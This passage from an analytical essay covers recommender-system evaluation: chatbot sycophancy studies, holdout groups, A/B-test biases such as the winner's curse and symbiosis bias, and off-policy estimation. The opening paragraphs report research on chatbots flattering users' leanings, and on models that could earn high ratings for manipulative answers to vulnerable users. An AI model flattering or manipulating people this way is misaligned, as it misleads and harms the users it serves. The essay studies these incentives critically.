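The largest and most reassuring of these experiments, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard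 deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already flatter people about as much as people want.

But these are averages, and a model that targets a minority can get good ratings from them for harmful answers even if the average person dislikes such answers. The tasks also gave people little reason to want what the pharmacist wanted, which was approval for something that would hurt them. A closer test would look at how ratings vary among people facing a real temptation.

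*Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 real conversations with Claude. At that rate, a million conversations would include more than 3,000 such cases, though these users aren't necessarily gameable, since someone in distress may still dislike bad advice. The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On invented prompts, it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer more likely to distort a person's beliefs or take over their decisions, so using such a model in place of users' own ratings wouldn't reliably remove the incentive to manipulate.

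## Holdout groups and A/B tests that share training data

Unlike outside researchers, a company can stop its feed from retraining during a study, because it decides which users get which version. It usually uses A/B tests, which work well when people react to a change immediately but often end before slower effects appear.

Suppose a feed starts showing more ads, and clicks on ads immediately rise by 10%. Over the following months, people learn to ignore ads, which eventually lowers that figure by 12 percentage points. Half of the loss comes in the first 30 days, half of the remainder in the next 30, and so on. During a two-week test, learning reduces the gain by less than 2 points on average, so the company sees a gain of about 8%. In the long run, clicks are 2% lower than before the change.

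To catch effects like this, a company can keep a holdout group of randomly chosen users who don't get a system, or its updates, for months or years. Comparing them with everyone else measures the combined effect of everything they missed.

### Ten gains that don't add up

Suppose a video app launches ten changes in a year, and each one raised viewing time by 0.5% in its A/B test. Together they should raise it by 1.005¹⁰ − 1, or about 5.1%. But at the end of the year, users with all ten changes watch only 2% more than a holdout group with none of them. Several things could explain the gap:

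- The test results were partly luck, and the company launched the changes that had been lucky.
- Some of the gains came from novelty and wore off.
- The changes overlapped, for example because two of them won the same spare ten minutes of people's evenings.
- The held-out users benefited too, because creators made better videos for everyone or because the old and new versions trained on the same data.
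- Different kinds of people had left the two groups by the end of the year.
- The holdout group was too small to measure the difference precisely.

Luck alone could make the measured gains add up to more than the true gains. Suppose the company tests 60 changes, each of which truly raises viewing by 0.2%, and each test has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.2 points. The company launches a change if its measured gain is statistically significant, which requires a gain above 0.39%. About ten changes pass, with measured gains that average 0.5% and add up to 5%, but their true gains add up to only 2%.

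*Overcoming the winner's curse*, a paper from Amazon, explains that a company is more likely to launch a feature when the test has overestimated its effect. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) warns that the same bias can mislead companies about how to choose launches. A rule that picks out flukes looks good on past experiments but does poorly on new ones.

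The company could check by retesting the ten changes on fresh users, though this takes as much traffic as the original tests. If the new results average 0.2%, luck explains the gap. In that case nothing has drifted, and the changes help less than the company believed.

### How Google separated habits from first reactions

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's search ads team measured how people learn to ignore ads. The team couldn't simply compare the first and last weeks of a long test, because the seasons and other updates to the system also changed the immediate effect, often by more than the learning the team wanted to measure.

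One solution was to give both groups the same system again for a period after the test. Any remaining difference then had to come from what people had learned. In the example of the feed with more ads, people who had seen the extra ads for 60 days would click about 9% less than the control group, even though both groups now saw the same ads.

That method gives no results until the test is over. To follow the learning as it happened, the team also gave the new version to a fresh random sample each day. These people had almost always had the old version before. On day 60 of the example, the comparison would look like this:

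| Group | Clicks on ads (old version = 100) |
|---|---|
| Old version throughout | 100 |
| New version today only | 110 |
| New version for 60 days | 101 |

The immediate effect is the rise from 100 to 110, and the learned effect is the fall from 110 to 101.

Hohnhold and colleagues show results for ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had been seeing. Each study took about three months, so the team built a model to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements. They had very few studies to fit the model to, and the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

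Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for the long-term effect. It also cut the number of ads on mobile search by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. This is solid evidence from a live product that a system can slowly change how people behave, and that short tests can give the wrong result. But it's a favourable case, because people who disliked the ads clicked less, so considering the long term brought Google's interests closer to theirs.

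The daily samples would be harder to interpret in a personalized feed. After someone has used the new version for 60 days, the system has learned from her reactions and shows her different posts than it shows a newcomer. Any difference in their behavior would therefore reflect both what she has learned and how the system has personalized her feed.

### Twitter's chronological 1%

When Twitter introduced its personalized timeline in 2016, it left out a random 1% of users worldwide. They continued to see posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which had nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of the other users.

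The researchers calculated how much more likely people with the ranked timeline were than people without it to see a party's tweets, using tweets by elected politicians between April and August 2020. A result of 100% means twice as likely. In Canada, the figure was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. The main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing party in six of the seven countries studied, and in Germany the difference wasn't statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

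Huszár and colleagues report two limitations. People in the control group still saw tweets shared by people with ranked timelines, which probably made the groups more alike and the measured effects too small. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve the ranking, so the system under study kept changing, partly because of the experiment. This weakens the control group as a check, because if staff adjust a ranking until it compares well with the holdout, a good comparison is no longer independent evidence that the ranking works well.

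A further difficulty is that users in the ranked group could switch personalization off, which would also shrink the difference.

The control group shows the effect of ranking compared with no ranking, but not the added effect of four years of retraining. To measure that, Twitter would have needed another group that kept the 2016 model. But a frozen model has no data on newer accounts and topics, so part of any difference would come from its age. A better comparison for detecting target revision would keep retraining the held-out model with the old scoring formula.

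### Facebook's users without ads

Facebook has kept ads out of the main feed of 0.5% of its users since 2013. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this holdout to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users. In 2022 they surveyed 53,083 users in 13 countries. They offered each person a random sum between $5 and $100 to deactivate their account for a month, and said they would pay some of those who accepted.

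The median user without ads wanted $31.95 to leave Facebook, and the median user with ads wanted $31.04, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so a company that judged the product by time alone would conclude that ads made it clearly worse.

The study can't establish that ads reduced value less than they reduced time. The 95% interval for the effect of ads on value runs from a loss of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25. A loss of $3.06 would be 9.6% of what people without ads wanted, so value might have fallen by as much as time did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that they measured what happens when one person stops seeing ads. If everyone did, Facebook would need another source of revenue, and the available products and their prices might change.

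Slides about the study by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the group as the holdout for Facebook's whole testing platform, which runs thousands of A/B tests a day. If its members also missed other new features, those might explain some of the difference in time. Even so, the survey is a useful model for studying drift. A holdout scored only on viewing time can show that a year of updates raised viewing time. To find out whether people were better off, researchers have to ask both groups something that the system wasn't trained on.

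### Size, cost and people who leave

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a test needs a standard error no larger than the effect divided by about 2.8. Viewing time varies a lot between people. If its standard deviation is twice its average, a holdout needs about 78,000 people to detect a 2% difference, and about 1.25 million to detect 0.5%. Facebook's 0.5% holdout has around 15 million people, which is enough for either. An app with a million users that holds out 1% has an 80% chance of detecting a 5.6% difference, and a lower chance of detecting even the full 5.1% in the earlier example. It would have to hold out about 8% of its users to detect 2%.

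A holdout also costs money. Facebook earned an average of $3.18 per user per month in early 2022, so showing no ads to 15 million people would cost it about $570 million a year at that rate. The real cost is lower, because advertisers who can't reach those people spend some of that money reaching others. For most holdouts, the larger cost is probably engineering, since staff have to keep an old version working while everything around it changes. Companies can also try to estimate a version's effect from existing logs, which avoids the cost of running it.

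A company can limit these drawbacks by releasing the holdout group each year and choosing a new one. But it then can't measure effects that build up over several years, and members of the new group start with whatever habits they have already formed using the product.

The longer a test lasts, the more people leave it. Suppose two groups each start with 500 light users, who watch 10 minutes a day, and 500 heavy users, who watch 60. The average is 35 minutes. One group gets a new version, which drives away 200 of its light users and changes nothing else. Average viewing among those who remain rises to 41 minutes, an apparent gain of 18%, while total viewing falls by 6%. Averaging over everyone originally assigned to the group, with zero minutes for those who left, correctly gives a 6% fall.

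This works only if the company can tell who has left. Many websites recognize people by cookies, small files stored in the browser, so someone who deletes them looks like one person leaving and another arriving. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* that such problems can outweigh the real difference between versions. Hohnhold and colleagues thought these problems were unlikely to explain Google's results, because there is no obvious reason why seeing better ads should affect which cookies survive.

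Facebook assigns people to groups by a calculation on their user ID, so they stay in the same group for as long as they keep the account. In the ads study, the median account age was more than 11 years and differed by only 11 days between the groups. However, 3.1% of people without ads answered the survey, compared with 2.4% of people with ads. The researchers reweighted the answers to correct for this, but reweighting can only account for differences that Facebook has recorded.

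### Whom to hold out

Facebook's held-out users don't know they are in a holdout group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say no ethics board reviewed their study, and five of the seven authors worked at Meta during the research. Sparing people ads without asking them is a mild intervention, but denying them a fix for scams or for posts that encourage self-harm would be much harder to justify. A company should give such fixes to everyone and accept that its holdout can't measure their effects.

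Testing a new version can also impose on people. Google changed how many ads some users saw for months at a time, though the results led it to show fewer ads to everyone. A company without a holdout is still experimenting on its users, since it gives all of them a system whose long-term effects nobody has measured. This is the strongest reason for having holdouts, which some proposals would make compulsory. Companies could at least tell users that such groups exist and let them opt out, although the people who opt out won't be a random sample.

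### Two versions, one pool of data

Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, but it doesn't keep them from affecting each other. Suppose ranking makes the tweets people read 10% angrier. Four points come from reordering tweets, and six come from authors writing angrier tweets because those do well. Held-out users also read what those authors write, so comparing the two groups shows an effect of only about 4%.

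Versions of a model can also distort an A/B test by affecting each other through their training data, an error called symbiosis bias. Suppose people would finish an average of 12 videos a day if everyone had a new version of a feed, and 10 if everyone had the old one. The company gives each version to half its users, and both versions retrain on everyone's reactions. Users then average 11.5 videos with the new version and 11 with the old one, so the test shows a gain of 0.5 instead of the true gain of 2.

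Brennan and colleagues use a simple model to show how it happens. The outcome for user *i* is

*β*(*i*'s version) + *δ*(*i*'s version) × *M* + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ × *γ*(*i*'s version, *j*'s version).

Here *β* is how well a version does by itself, *M* is the number of items it can recommend, and *δ* is how much it gains from each extra item. The last term adds up what the version gains from other users' data. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is how useful user *j*'s data are for recommending items to user *i*, and *γ* is how much *i*'s version gains from data that *j*'s version collected.

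To get the numbers in the example, let each version score 8 before learning from other people, let the weights add up to 1, and let the gains from data be:

| | From the new version's data | From the old version's data |
|---|---|---|
| New version gains | 4 | 3 |
| Old version gains | 4 | 2 |

With everyone on one version, the new version scores 8 + 4 = 12 and the old one scores 8 + 2 = 10. In the half-and-half test, the new version scores 8 + 2 + 1.5 = 11.5 and the old one scores 8 + 2 + 1 = 11. The new version's lead falls from 2 to 0.5 because its only advantage is that it collects better data, perhaps by exploring more, and in the test the old version trains on that data too.

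A small holdout makes this problem worse. If 1% of users keep the old version and it continues to train on everyone's data, 99% of its training data comes from users of the new version. The old version then scores 11.98 against the new version's 11.99, so a true gain of 2 is measured as 0.01. This could explain much of a gap like the one between 5.1% and 2%. Twitter's control group avoided the problem because putting tweets in date order requires no training.

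### Keeping the versions apart

The obvious remedy is to train each version only on data from its own users, which Brennan and colleagues call a data-diverted experiment. In the example, each version then learns from half as much data, so the scores are 8 + 2 = 10 and 8 + 1 = 9. The measured gain is 1, which is closer to the truth but still too small. The error can be much larger if the groups are unequal. If only 1% of users had the old version, that version would learn from almost no data and score about 8, and the new version would seem better by nearly 4. The example probably exaggerates this error, because the first data usually improve a version more than later data do, but an unequal split would still put the version with fewer users at a disadvantage. One solution is to compare two small groups of equal size and leave everyone else out of the test.

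A cluster-randomized experiment assigns whole groups of similar users, such as countries, to one version. If 80% of what the system learns about each user comes from others in the same cluster, only the other 20% comes from a mix of both versions. In the example, the results are then 11.9 and 10.2, a gain of 1.7. But there are far fewer countries than users, which widens the margin of error. By Brennan and colleagues' rough estimate, it grows with the square root of the average cluster size, so clusters of 10,000 people would make it 100 times wider in the worst case, where everyone in a cluster behaves alike.

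A user-corpus co-diverted experiment splits both users and items, and each half of the users sees only its own half of the items. The scores therefore also reflect a smaller catalogue.

| Design | Measured gain in the example (true gain 2) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | 0.5 | Each version learns from the other's data |
| Data-diverted | 1 | Each version has half the data |
| Cluster-randomized | 1.7 | Less precise, and depends on good clusters |
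| User-corpus co-diverted | 1, or less if the new version benefits more from a large catalogue | Half the data and half the items |

These figures depend on the example, and clusters do well in it because I assumed good ones would be available.

In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, Brennan and colleagues found that all three designs reduced the error. In their main comparison, dividing both users and items worked best, and using clusters worked worst. When data was shared, the worst errors overstated how often people took up a recommender's suggestions by a factor of nearly ten.

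The best field evidence comes from the country test described earlier, in which boosting new content in some countries seemed to spill over into others with similar viewing. A quarter of the countries got the boost, and among those, overlap in viewing with other boosted countries made almost no difference. This fits the model, because data about new content help most where the system isn't already collecting them. But Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of each country before and during the test isn't rigorous proof. The result suggests that symbiosis bias exists in a live product, but it doesn't show how large the bias usually is.

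*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) proposes training both versions on all the data, with each record weighted differently for each version. A separate model estimates how likely each record is to have come from the new version's users. If the groups are equal in size and that estimate is 75%, the record counts 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times when training the new version and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 times when training the old one. Records that are equally likely under both versions count once for each. If the estimates are right, each version trains on the mix of data it would have collected by itself.

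Si tested this on a simulated video app by measuring how a change in the scoring formula affected the share of short videos. The estimate was off by an average of 1.8 percentage points with ordinary shared training and 1.1 with both models frozen. Splitting the data reduced the average error to 0.3 points and weighting reduced it to 0.2, but results from splitting varied far more from one test to the next.

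Si compared two identical versions and found that both methods produce too many false positives. A standard statistical test should find a difference in about 5% of such comparisons. For the share of short videos, it found one in 45% of comparisons with weighting and 94% with split data, compared with 4% when the versions shared data. The usual formula for margins of error treats users as independent, but everyone in a group depends on the same trained model, so a chance difference between the models affects the whole group. A company that adopted either method would need a new way to calculate its margins of error.

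### When the test still picks the better version

Companies often care more about which version is better than about the size of the difference. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, found that a shared-data test picks the right winner when the worse version explores too much, because that version keeps wasting impressions whatever data it receives. The test can pick the wrong winner when the worse version explores too little, because the other version's data make up for this weakness.

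In the earlier feed, topic A pleases people 50% of the time and topic B 60%. Suppose the feed pools reactions within groups of similar users, and an A/B test compares two versions of it. One always shows the topic that is currently ahead, while the other picks at random 10% of the time. If they share data, the reactions to the random picks soon put B ahead in both versions. The version that never explores then shows B every time and pleases people 60% of the time. The exploring version loses the test with 59.5%, because its random picks still sometimes show A.

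If the company then gives everyone the winner, nothing corrects an unlucky start. By the earlier figures, topic A starts ahead in about 26% of groups, and in 65% of those the feed never returns to B. About one group in six therefore stays at 50%, so the average is at most 58.3%. The company wouldn't notice at once, because the feed already has the test's data on these two topics and the loss would come only with new ones.

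Li and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They measure regret, the total shortfall compared with always making the best choice. When a version that never explores runs alone, its regret grows in proportion to time. When it shares data with a standard exploring method, its regret stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs, while the exploring method's regret keeps growing. The proofs cover simple algorithms that choose among a fixed set of options, so they are only a guide to what happens in a real feed.

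Even when a test picks the right winner, the size of the measured gain can matter. In the example with 12 and 10 videos, the new version came out ahead by only 0.5. If the margin of error were 0.6, the company might drop a change whose true gain was 2.

A bias against exploration in A/B tests could gradually remove exploration from a product over many tests, since each reduction would look like an improvement. The theory implies this, but nobody appears to have measured it in a live system.

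Li and colleagues suggest a warning sign companies could look for as they gradually release a new version. If giving the apparent winner more traffic makes the overall average fall, the test may have picked the wrong version. They show that this check would expose the version that never explores and wouldn't raise a false alarm when both versions explore enough. On a real product, though, the stages of a release happen in different weeks, so a holiday or an unrelated update could also move the average. Companies could avoid this by trying different splits at the same time in separate groups of countries, but with so few groups, they could detect only a large fall.

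## Estimating an untried system from logged data

A/B tests and holdout groups can measure only systems that real people are using. To judge a new version before anyone uses it, a company can estimate from existing logs how it would have performed. This is called counterfactual or off-policy evaluation. The company can use the same logs to evaluate many candidates, and can reject bad ones without exposing users to them.

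The obstacle is exposure bias, since the new version would often have shown things that the old one didn't.

### Reweighting the log

Suppose a policy chose at random between items A and B in each of 1,000 sessions. It showed A 800 times, with 80 successes, and B 200 times, with 40 successes, so its overall success rate was 0.12. The company wants to know what the success rate would have been under a policy that showed B 70% of the time.

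The usual method is inverse-propensity weighting. A propensity is the probability with which the old policy made the choice it did. The method multiplies each logged outcome by how much likelier the new policy is to make that choice, then takes the average:

estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ *r*ᵢ × *π*ₙₑw(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / *π*ₒₗd(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of sessions, *r*ᵢ is the outcome of session *i* (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), *a*ᵢ is the item the old policy showed, and *x*ᵢ is the information it had about the user. Each *π* is a policy's probability of showing that item to that user.

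| Item | Successes | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 140 |

The weighted successes add up to 170, so the estimate is 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.02.

In a real feed, the probability of showing a given item differs from user to user, so the log has to record the probability of every choice. If it does, the estimate is right on average even when the old policy showed B mainly to people who like it.

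### What breaks the estimate

Suppose instead that the old policy always gave B to the same 200 fans of B and always gave A to everyone else. The totals could be identical, but B's 20% success rate would come only from its fans, and there would be no evidence in the log of how other people react to B. The formula would give 0.052, because it leaves out every case where the new policy would make a choice the old one never made for that person.

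Missing probabilities are another problem. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Meta's advertising system, auctions, filters and business rules alter the ranking model's choices before anyone sees them, and nobody logs the resulting probabilities. A team can estimate the probabilities, but a mistake can lead it to choose the wrong policy. If the team in the example believed that the old policy showed B 40% of the time, its estimate for the new policy would be 0.11, and it would reject a better policy. That mistake would be obvious with two items but hard to spot in a feed.

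Even correct probabilities make the estimate unreliable when they are small. If the old policy had shown B in only 1% of sessions, B's weight would be 70. With ten showings of B among the 1,000 sessions, each success would add 0.07 to the estimate. Two successes would give the right answer, 0.17, but one would give 0.10 and three would give 0.24. There's a 38% chance of one success or none, and the new policy would then look no better than the old one.

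### What the remedies cost

Clipping caps the weights. With a cap of 10, the estimate in the 1% example varies much less, but it averages about 0.05, less than a third of the true value. Clipping undervalues actions the old policy rarely took, so it puts the candidates that differ most from that policy at a disadvantage.

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) use a stricter version in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, a study of the advertising system of Microsoft's Bing search engine. They discard sessions whose weights are too large and calculate how much the estimate could be missing. In the example, discarding the ten showings of B leaves an estimate of 0.03 that covers only 30% of the new policy's choices. The other 70% might always succeed or never succeed, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.73. With a range that wide, the company should show B more often,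 because more logs of the same kind would barely narrow it.

Self-normalization divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions. Suppose the old policy happened to show B 15 times instead of ten, with three successes, and A 985 times, with 98 successes. The ordinary estimate would be 0.24 and the self-normalized one 0.18. Self-normalization makes the estimate less sensitive to this kind of luck but adds a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows. The estimate still depends on very few showings of B.

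*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) adapted the doubly robust estimator from statistics. The estimator averages a reward model's predictions for the new policy's choices, then adds a weighted average of the model's errors on the logged choices. In the original example, suppose the model correctly predicts A's success rate as 0.10 but underestimates B's at 0.15. The predictions alone give an estimate of 0.135. The model predicted 30 successes from B and there were 40, so the correction is 10 × 3.5 / 1,000 = 0.035, which brings the estimate back to 0.17.

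The name refers to the estimate being right if either the logging probabilities or the reward model is right. With the team's mistaken probability of 40%, an accurate reward model would still give 0.17, because it would leave no errors to correct. If both are wrong, the estimate is wrong too, and here it would be about 0.15. Large weights also remain a problem, since they now multiply the reward model's errors. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) works out how mistakes in each part affect the estimate's bias and variance.

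### Randomness on purpose

Comparing groups in logged data can mislead. Bottou and colleagues found that people clicked the second ad on a Bing page 7.5% of the time when the top ad was strong and 6.2% of the time when it wasn't, so a strong top ad seemed to help the ad below it. But when they split the pages by the second ad's predicted click rate, people clicked it less often below a strong top ad in both groups (4.8% against 5.1% where the predicted rate was low, and 15.6% against 18.1% where it was high). The overall comparison was probably misleading because people who are shopping click more on every ad and also see stronger ones. Splitting the pages by another factor could reverse the result again.

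Deliberate randomness avoids this, because a random number is unrelated to what the user wants. Bottou and colleagues randomly varied the minimum score an ad needed to appear above the search results, usually multiplying it by a number between 0.52 and 1.74. They collected 22 million pages over five weeks and used them to estimate the effect of other minimum scores. They also ran a live test with a minimum 18% lower, and the estimates closely matched its results. The randomness slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

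A little earlier, Yahoo had shown randomly chosen lead stories to some visitors to its front page. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used the log to test algorithms, counting only the visits on which an algorithm would have picked the story the visitor actually saw. By this measure, the paper's personalized algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a standard one that ignored who the visitor was. When every story is equally likely to be shown, this "replay" method is the same as self-normalized weighting.

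Replay is accurate but discards most of the log. A follow-up paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), tested replay on a log of about 40 million visits. About 20 stories were available at any moment, so replay could use only about one visit in 20. The estimated click rate was still very close to the live one on each of ten days.

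Replay can also test an algorithm that keeps learning, but a single run may mislead. The follow-up describes an algorithm that settles permanently on a good or a bad option depending on its first visitor. However long the log is, one replay shows either perfect results or total failure. It takes repeated replays to see that the two outcomes are equally likely. The same problem arises with a feed that can get stuck on the worse of two topics.

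Random choices, like other forms of exploration, sometimes show users worse items than the system would otherwise have picked. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) shows how to reduce this when a company wants to compare just two policies. Items that both policies would show with the same probability cancel out of the comparison, so the experiment can concentrate on items where the probabilities differ.

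### How well estimates have matched live tests

Netflix serves a small share of its traffic with a randomized policy and logs the exact probability of each choice. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, call this the most important factor in making offline estimates follow live results. They tested three new ways of choosing the artwork for a title. For one artwork format, they estimated offline gains of 1.1%, 2.2% and 5.7%. In live tests across all formats, only the third produced a significant gain, of 0.13% on Netflix's main measure of how well people discover titles.

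The estimates correctly predicted the winner, but a 2.2% gain on one format did not guarantee a measurable gain overall. For video previews, the offline and live results also agreed on which of two new models was better. This is weak evidence because the live gains were 0.187% and 0.193%, a difference probably well within the margin of error.

*Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader Netflix framework for estimating how much engagement Netflix would lose if it removed a title or a row of titles and the recommender substituted its next choice. To simulate removing a title, engineers count a showing in the randomized log if it matches the policy's top choice, or its second choice when the removed title would have come first. They then compare self-normalized estimates with and without the title. For rows, they use a related estimator, treat any probability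 below 0.0001 as 0.0001, and require at least 100 observations.

Netflix had also removed rows in 11 live A/B tests, and the estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the losses those tests measured. This is good evidence that the framework can distinguish valuable rows from dispensable ones, but weaker evidence that it gets the size of the losses right. If the 82% comes from fitting a line, as is usual, doubling every estimate would not change it. The framework has also exposed a fault in a retraining loop. When one title's estimated value suddenly dropped while similar titles held steady, engineers found that some of the title's positive reactions had been assigned wrongly in the model's training data.

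Meta's advertising team had a harder job because it lacked logged probabilities. Malmir and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which policy had produced each ad impression and calculated weights from its predictions. They then compared several estimators with the live results of five candidate policies. The table shows three of the estimators, averaged over 50 random samples of the data. The last two use a reward model trained on reweighted logs.

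| Estimator | Picked the best of five | Average error in click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 24% | 4.1% |
| Reward model alone | 40% | 11.6% |
| Doubly robust | 44% | 2.0% |

Guessing would pick the best candidate 20% of the time. The reward model had the largest errors but chose better than weighting did, probably because an error that affects every candidate equally doesn't change their order. Such an error doesn't lower a correlation either, so the 0.95 correlation between predicted and actual love reactions at Meta shows that the predictions rose and fell with the results, but they could still have been consistently too high or too low.

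These candidates were also nearly tied. The reward model's top candidate led the runner-up by only 0.15% on average, and the two switched order in 24 of the 50 samples. Malmir and colleagues conclude that Meta should settle such cases with a live test. In their simulations, where the candidates differed more, the doubly robust method picked the best one at least 90% of the time.

### The people in the log stay the same

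All these estimates describe users as they were when the company logged their reactions. The standard formula gives the logged choices new weights, but it assumes that a person would react to an item in the same way whatever the system had shown them before. It therefore can't show how months with a new policy would change people, which matters most for drift.

Bottou and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They asked how Bing would have performed with different settings "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", and called this an isolation assumption. Their live test couldn't have exposed a failure of the assumption, because they randomized individual page views rather than people. The same person could get the old settings on one search and the new ones on the next. If people had slowly learned to ignore ads after seeing more of them, as Google later found, the estimates and the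 live test would still have agreed. Bottou and colleagues recommend watching other measures alongside revenue, such as human ratings of ad relevance.

Yahoo's engineers saw a small version of the problem within a single visit. People in the live group kept seeing the same winning story and probably became less likely to click it, while people in the random group saw a mixture. The engineers made the two groups comparable by counting repeated views of a story as one view, but this left out any loss of interest caused by the repetition.

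A one-step estimate can lead a company to choose the wrong policy, as with the video app that shows Mira two videos a night. Suppose the app's log comes from many people like her, and that it picked feud videos at random 10% of the time. People played 60% of the cookery videos but only 42.5% of the feud videos, because most feud videos in the log were the first that someone had seen. The estimate is therefore 0.85 plays for a night of feud videos and 1.2 for a night of cookery. A night of feud videos would actually get 1.3, because the first video makes people keener on the second. In this case the error keeps Mira from being shown the feud, but a company considering an all-feud policy would also get no warning that the policy changes people.

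### Following people over many steps

A sequential estimator can account for that change by weighting whole histories instead of single choices. In Mira's app, 1% of nights in the log have two feud videos. Each of those nights gets a weight of 100, and the estimate for the all-feud policy averages 1.3 plays, which is the correct value.

*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) explains that the weight of a history is the product of the weights at every step. Such products quickly become enormous. In the earlier example, the old policy shows B 20% of the time and the new one 70%. If each person sees ten items, the new policy would show B every time to 2.8% of people. The old policy would do so for about one person in ten million, and that person's history would have a weight of about 276,000. By a common rule of thumb, a log of a million people would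 be as informative as observing about 80 people under the new policy. With 20 items, it would be less informative than observing one person, and many people see more than 20 posts in an evening.

Researchers call this the curse of horizon. Some estimators weaken it, for instance by weighting each reaction only by the choices before it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that this doesn't always reduce the variance over a finite horizon, but also finds conditions under which the reduction is large.

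Estimates are more reliable when the new policy stays close to the current one. If the new policy showed B 21% of the time instead of 20%, a log of 1,000 items per person would still be about as informative as a log half its size. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (Qiu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that considers only very small changes to how often food deliveries are late. The system weights each order by the inverse of the estimated chance of the outcome it had, late or on time, then compares what customers do over the following weeks. Each comparison needs only one weight instead of a long product of weights.

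A test of the method used a simulated market of 100,000 customers, in which faster dispatch reduced late orders by about four percentage points. This raised customers' value to the business by 0.9% in the first week, about 4% by the fourth, and 5.5% to 6% after three months. The method, using data collected before the change, predicted a gain of 5.3% or 5.6%, depending on whether it followed customers for 56 or 70 days. Simply comparing late orders with punctual ones gave an estimate of 61%. Uber keeps its real results confidential, and the simulation was built to satisfy the method's main assumption, that lateness is effectively random among orders with the same recorded features.

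A feed's operators could randomize a few posts and then track viewers' reactions for several weeks. That would measure how showing slightly more of one kind of post affects later reactions. It would be little help in predicting the effects of a very different ranking, and it wouldn't reveal whether people welcome the change unless someone also asked them.

Designers can also run the new policy on a learned model of users, as Carroll and colleagues did to predict preference shifts. This avoids the huge weights, but errors accumulate because each wrongly predicted reaction changes what the policy shows next and moves the simulation further from the logged data. If the model has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step, about 37% of simulated histories are free of serious mistakes after 100 steps.

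A policy trained on simulated users can also learn to exploit errors in the user model, and that model would then overrate the policy when used to evaluate it. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates its policies with a separately trained model, on users excluded from both models' training data. This should help, although two models trained on the same logs can share errors. Industrial uses also tend to have short horizons. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), for instance, uses a model of user feedback to estimate the value of a single session.

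*UserArena* (2026) compares eight simulators of online shoppers with a real A/B test of two ranking policies. The best simulator produced 0.71 times the real effect on clicks. The general-purpose language model GPT-6-Sol produced 1.58 times the effect and GPT-6-Luna 2.15 times, while the other five produced less than 0.3 times. All eight predicted the correct winner, but with only one A/B test, a random guess would have had an even chance of being right. The comparison also covers only clicks. To check a simulator's predictions about how people change over months, a company would need data from real people who had used each version for that long.

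## Changing the target, limiting the update and checking the release

The obvious way to fix a feed that has drifted is to give it a better target. Meta tried this on Reels, Facebook's short-video feed, by asking viewers about the videos they had just watched. YouTube had done much the same years earlier, but Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports results.

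### Training a feed on survey answers

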